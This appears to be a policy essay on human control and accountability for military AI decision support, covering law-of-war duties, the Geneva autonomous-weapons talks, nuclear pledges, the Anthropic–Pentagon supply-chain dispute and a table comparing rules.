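In the bill for 2027, the Senate Armed Services Committee has proposed a new command for robotic and autonomous systems. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* notes that the provision exists only in the Senate's version. The command would have its own budget and authority over operational testing, so the officers testing the systems would work for a command whose success depends on fielding them. That arrangement deserves scrutiny, especially because the Pentagon's independent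 testing office has half its former staff.

### Who answers for a wrong target

The law of war still applies when a force acts on an AI recommendation. Under the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify the target, and must cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes clear that the target is not a military one. The United States has not joined that treaty, but its law-of-war manual requires feasible precautions to verify targets. If a drone could look at the cold store in ten minutes without endangering anyone, a commander would find it hard to argue that checking was not feasible.

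Punishing an individual is more difficult. Courts judge commanders on the information they had, or reasonably should have had, at the time. War crimes generally require intent or, before some courts, recklessness, so a commander who relies in good faith on a false database entry has probably made a mistake rather than committed a crime. Commanders can also be liable for failing to prevent subordinates' crimes that they knew or should have known about, but software is not a subordinate and an analyst's honest mistake is not a crime.

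This can mean that no individual is criminally liable for a death, although the state remains responsible for violations by its forces. It also makes the record of what a commander saw on screen very important. If, as CNN's sources claimed, senior officers approved strikes in Iran despite warnings that the records were outdated, their position is much worse than if the screen had shown nothing. This gives commanders a reason to prefer software that displays fewer warnings. Armed forces could remove that incentive by making it an offence to switch the warnings off.

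Weapons that keep learning after deployment would make it even harder to assign responsibility. Homeland Security News Wire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* argues that certification loses its value once a weapon has changed in response to battlefield data, which an enemy can manipulate. It concedes that its two examples from Ukraine involve autonomy rather than learning. In one, a developer claimed that ten Ukrainian drones had chosen and attacked targets after losing their communications link. In the other, investigators found no antenna for an operator on a Russian drone that had killed three civilians.

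The White House memorandum keeps commanders "responsible and accountable", but the obligations in the paragraph containing that phrase concern free speech, ideological bias, surveillance and privacy. Commanders' responsibility for striking the wrong building comes from the law of war and military law, as it did before AI.

### The talks in Geneva

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons is a 1980 treaty under which states have restricted mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its members have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade. On 21 November 2026 they gave a group of government experts two years to develop an instrument and to recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that the conference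 settled on the word "develop" because some delegations objected to "negotiate" in the mandate.

About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The convention under which the talks took place has 128 member states and works by consensus, so a single objection can block an agreement. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome of the talks a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible. The Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity and pointed to a General Assembly committee resolution approved in October, in which 163 states called for treaty negotiations.

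Nakamitsu has a point if the comparison is with 2021, when the previous review conference agreed only to spend ten days of the next year considering proposals. The experts have also reached consensus on elements of a possible instrument. But the same countries can still block a treaty in 2028. Human Rights Watch favours negotiating outside the convention, as governments did for landmines and cluster munitions. That would probably produce a stronger text but leave out several of the countries that build the weapons.

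Neither route would help the duty commander much, because the talks concern autonomous weapons. A ban limited to such weapons could even encourage token approval, because a force could add a person who clicks "approve" every 20 seconds and call the result decision support. To prevent this, the instrument would have to specify what counts as human intervention, which governments have found very hard to define.

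### The Political Declaration and the nuclear pledges

The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023, and nearly 60 states had endorsed it by late 2024. It expressly covers decision support. Endorsing states agree to have senior officials oversee high-consequence uses, to be able to deactivate systems that behave in unintended ways, and to train the people who use or approve military AI to reduce automation bias. Its coverage is the best of any international text, but it isn't binding and has no inspectors.

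By a broad count, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have given some public assurance that people will control the use of nuclear weapons. The wording of these assurances varies in ways that matter for decision support. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France promised human control and involvement in all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. In November 2024 Biden and China's president, Xi Jinping, affirmed human control over "the decision to use nuclear weapons".

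Suppose software merges the data from all the warning sensors into a single message, "missile attack, 99 per cent", and a president decides to launch because of it. This would satisfy the 2024 wording, since a person made the decision, but it would arguably break the 2022 promise, because nobody took part in producing the warning. The broader 2022 wording is therefore much more useful, though having a person merely forward the software's message might count as "involvement".

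All these pledges are political, so a later government can abandon them without breaking a treaty, and no outsider can inspect a nuclear command system to check them. They still have some value because officers and legislators can cite them when somebody proposes to automate a step. The American defence authorisation act for 2025 also made it national policy that AI should not compromise the principle of "positive human actions" in carrying out a president's nuclear decisions. The White House cannot rescind that policy the way it rescinded Biden's memorandum.

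### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Companies can also try to limit by contract how their software is used. Anthropic had a $200 million Pentagon contract and was the first leading AI company with models on classified networks. It refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass domestic surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon insisted on "all lawful use", according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. On 27 February 2026, the day before the first strikes on Iran, Trump and Hegseth announced on social media that they would remove the company from the federal supply chain. Hegseth formally found a "significant supply chain risk" on 3 March, and the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days.

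The Pentagon's best argument is that suppliers who add their own limits on the use of force gain some power over military operations without answering to voters. Elected leaders are accountable for the use of force, and Congress and the courts set its legal limits. A model that refuses a task halfway through an operation could also endanger troops. The White House later made this concern policy by ordering that no company be able to disable or degrade AI that the armed forces depend on.

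Anthropic argued that current models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, and said it had stated its conditions openly. It also accused the government of punishing it for its views. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* describes a filing by 17 former officials in support of Anthropic. They noted that Hegseth had announced the outcome four days before he made the formal finding, and they feared that other developers would drop safeguards to avoid the same treatment. The Pentagon could have ended the contract and bought from another company without declaring Anthropic a risk.

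Two courts have reached opposite results because the government relied on two statutes. On 27 August a federal judge in California set aside the designation under the first statute, which requires a risk that "an adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system. She found that good-faith enforcement of contract terms did not fit that definition. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the exclusion under the second statute by two votes to one. That statute refers to "any person" who may "manipulate" a product, and the majority held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks was manipulation, whatever the motive. On a broad reading, the holding could apply to almost any commercial LLM, since developers train nearly all of them to refuse some tasks.

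The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, wrote that the law does not cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, apparently a repost of an ABC News report. The appeals court had earlier refused to suspend the exclusion during the case. It reasoned that Anthropic's likely losses were mainly financial while the Pentagon was buying technology in wartime, according to Thubron's *Anthropic just lost another round in its fight with the Pentagon*.

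Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no broadly significant legal question, according to Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are a thin basis for a forecast. No decision on the request appears to be public, so for now the Pentagon may keep Anthropic out.

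The outcome will matter a lot to AI companies but less to the duty commander. Anthropic's red line concerned weapons that act without a person, so if Claude ranked targets inside Maven and an officer approved them, that use did not cross it. A company's conditions also end with its contract, and the next supplier may not set any.

### What the rules leave out

The directive and the principles deal mostly with information and the means to intervene, probably because engineers can build displays and off switches, and much less with time. The directive limits how long a weapon may pursue an engagement, but it sets no minimum time for a person to consider an engagement before approving it. The law of war comes closest to setting one, because a planner who could have waited for a photograph but did not may have failed to take a feasible precaution. A fixed minimum would be unworkable in missile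 defence, but that does not justify omitting one for strikes that staff plan overnight.

Authentication mostly falls under separate rules for military networks and codes, many of them secret. This separation is reasonable as long as a person receives the order. If software receives it, the rules on authentication have to be coordinated with those on human control, because a valid signature no longer shows that anyone has approved the order. The 2025 act connects the two, at least for nuclear weapons, since its statement of policy also covers the validation of communications from command authorities.

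| Rule | Authority | Information | Time | Means to intervene | Authentication of orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law of war | Duty not to carry out clearly unlawful attacks | Everything feasible to verify the target | Only as part of what is feasible | Duty to cancel or suspend | No |
| Directive 3000.09 (weapon systems only) | Operator selects targets for semi-autonomous weapons | Clear displays and auditable data | No minimum for decisions | Clear ways to deactivate functions | Protection from tampering, but no specific rule on orders |
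| Pentagon AI principles and tenets | General responsibility of staff | Understandable, auditable AI | No | Ability to disengage or deactivate | No |
| June 2026 memorandum | Respect for the chain of command | Training, and notice to the government of suppliers' changes | No | Ability to monitor and correct | General AI security only |
| Political Declaration | Senior oversight of high-consequence uses | Training, including on automation bias | No | Ability to deactivate | No |
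| 2022 nuclear pledge | Human control of decisions on use | Human involvement in informing them | No | Not specified | No |
| Nuclear policy in the 2025 act | Positive human action to carry out decisions | No | No | Not specified | Yes, as a statement of policy |
| UN convention on conventional weapons | Nothing yet | Nothing yet | Nothing yet | Nothing yet | Nothing yet |
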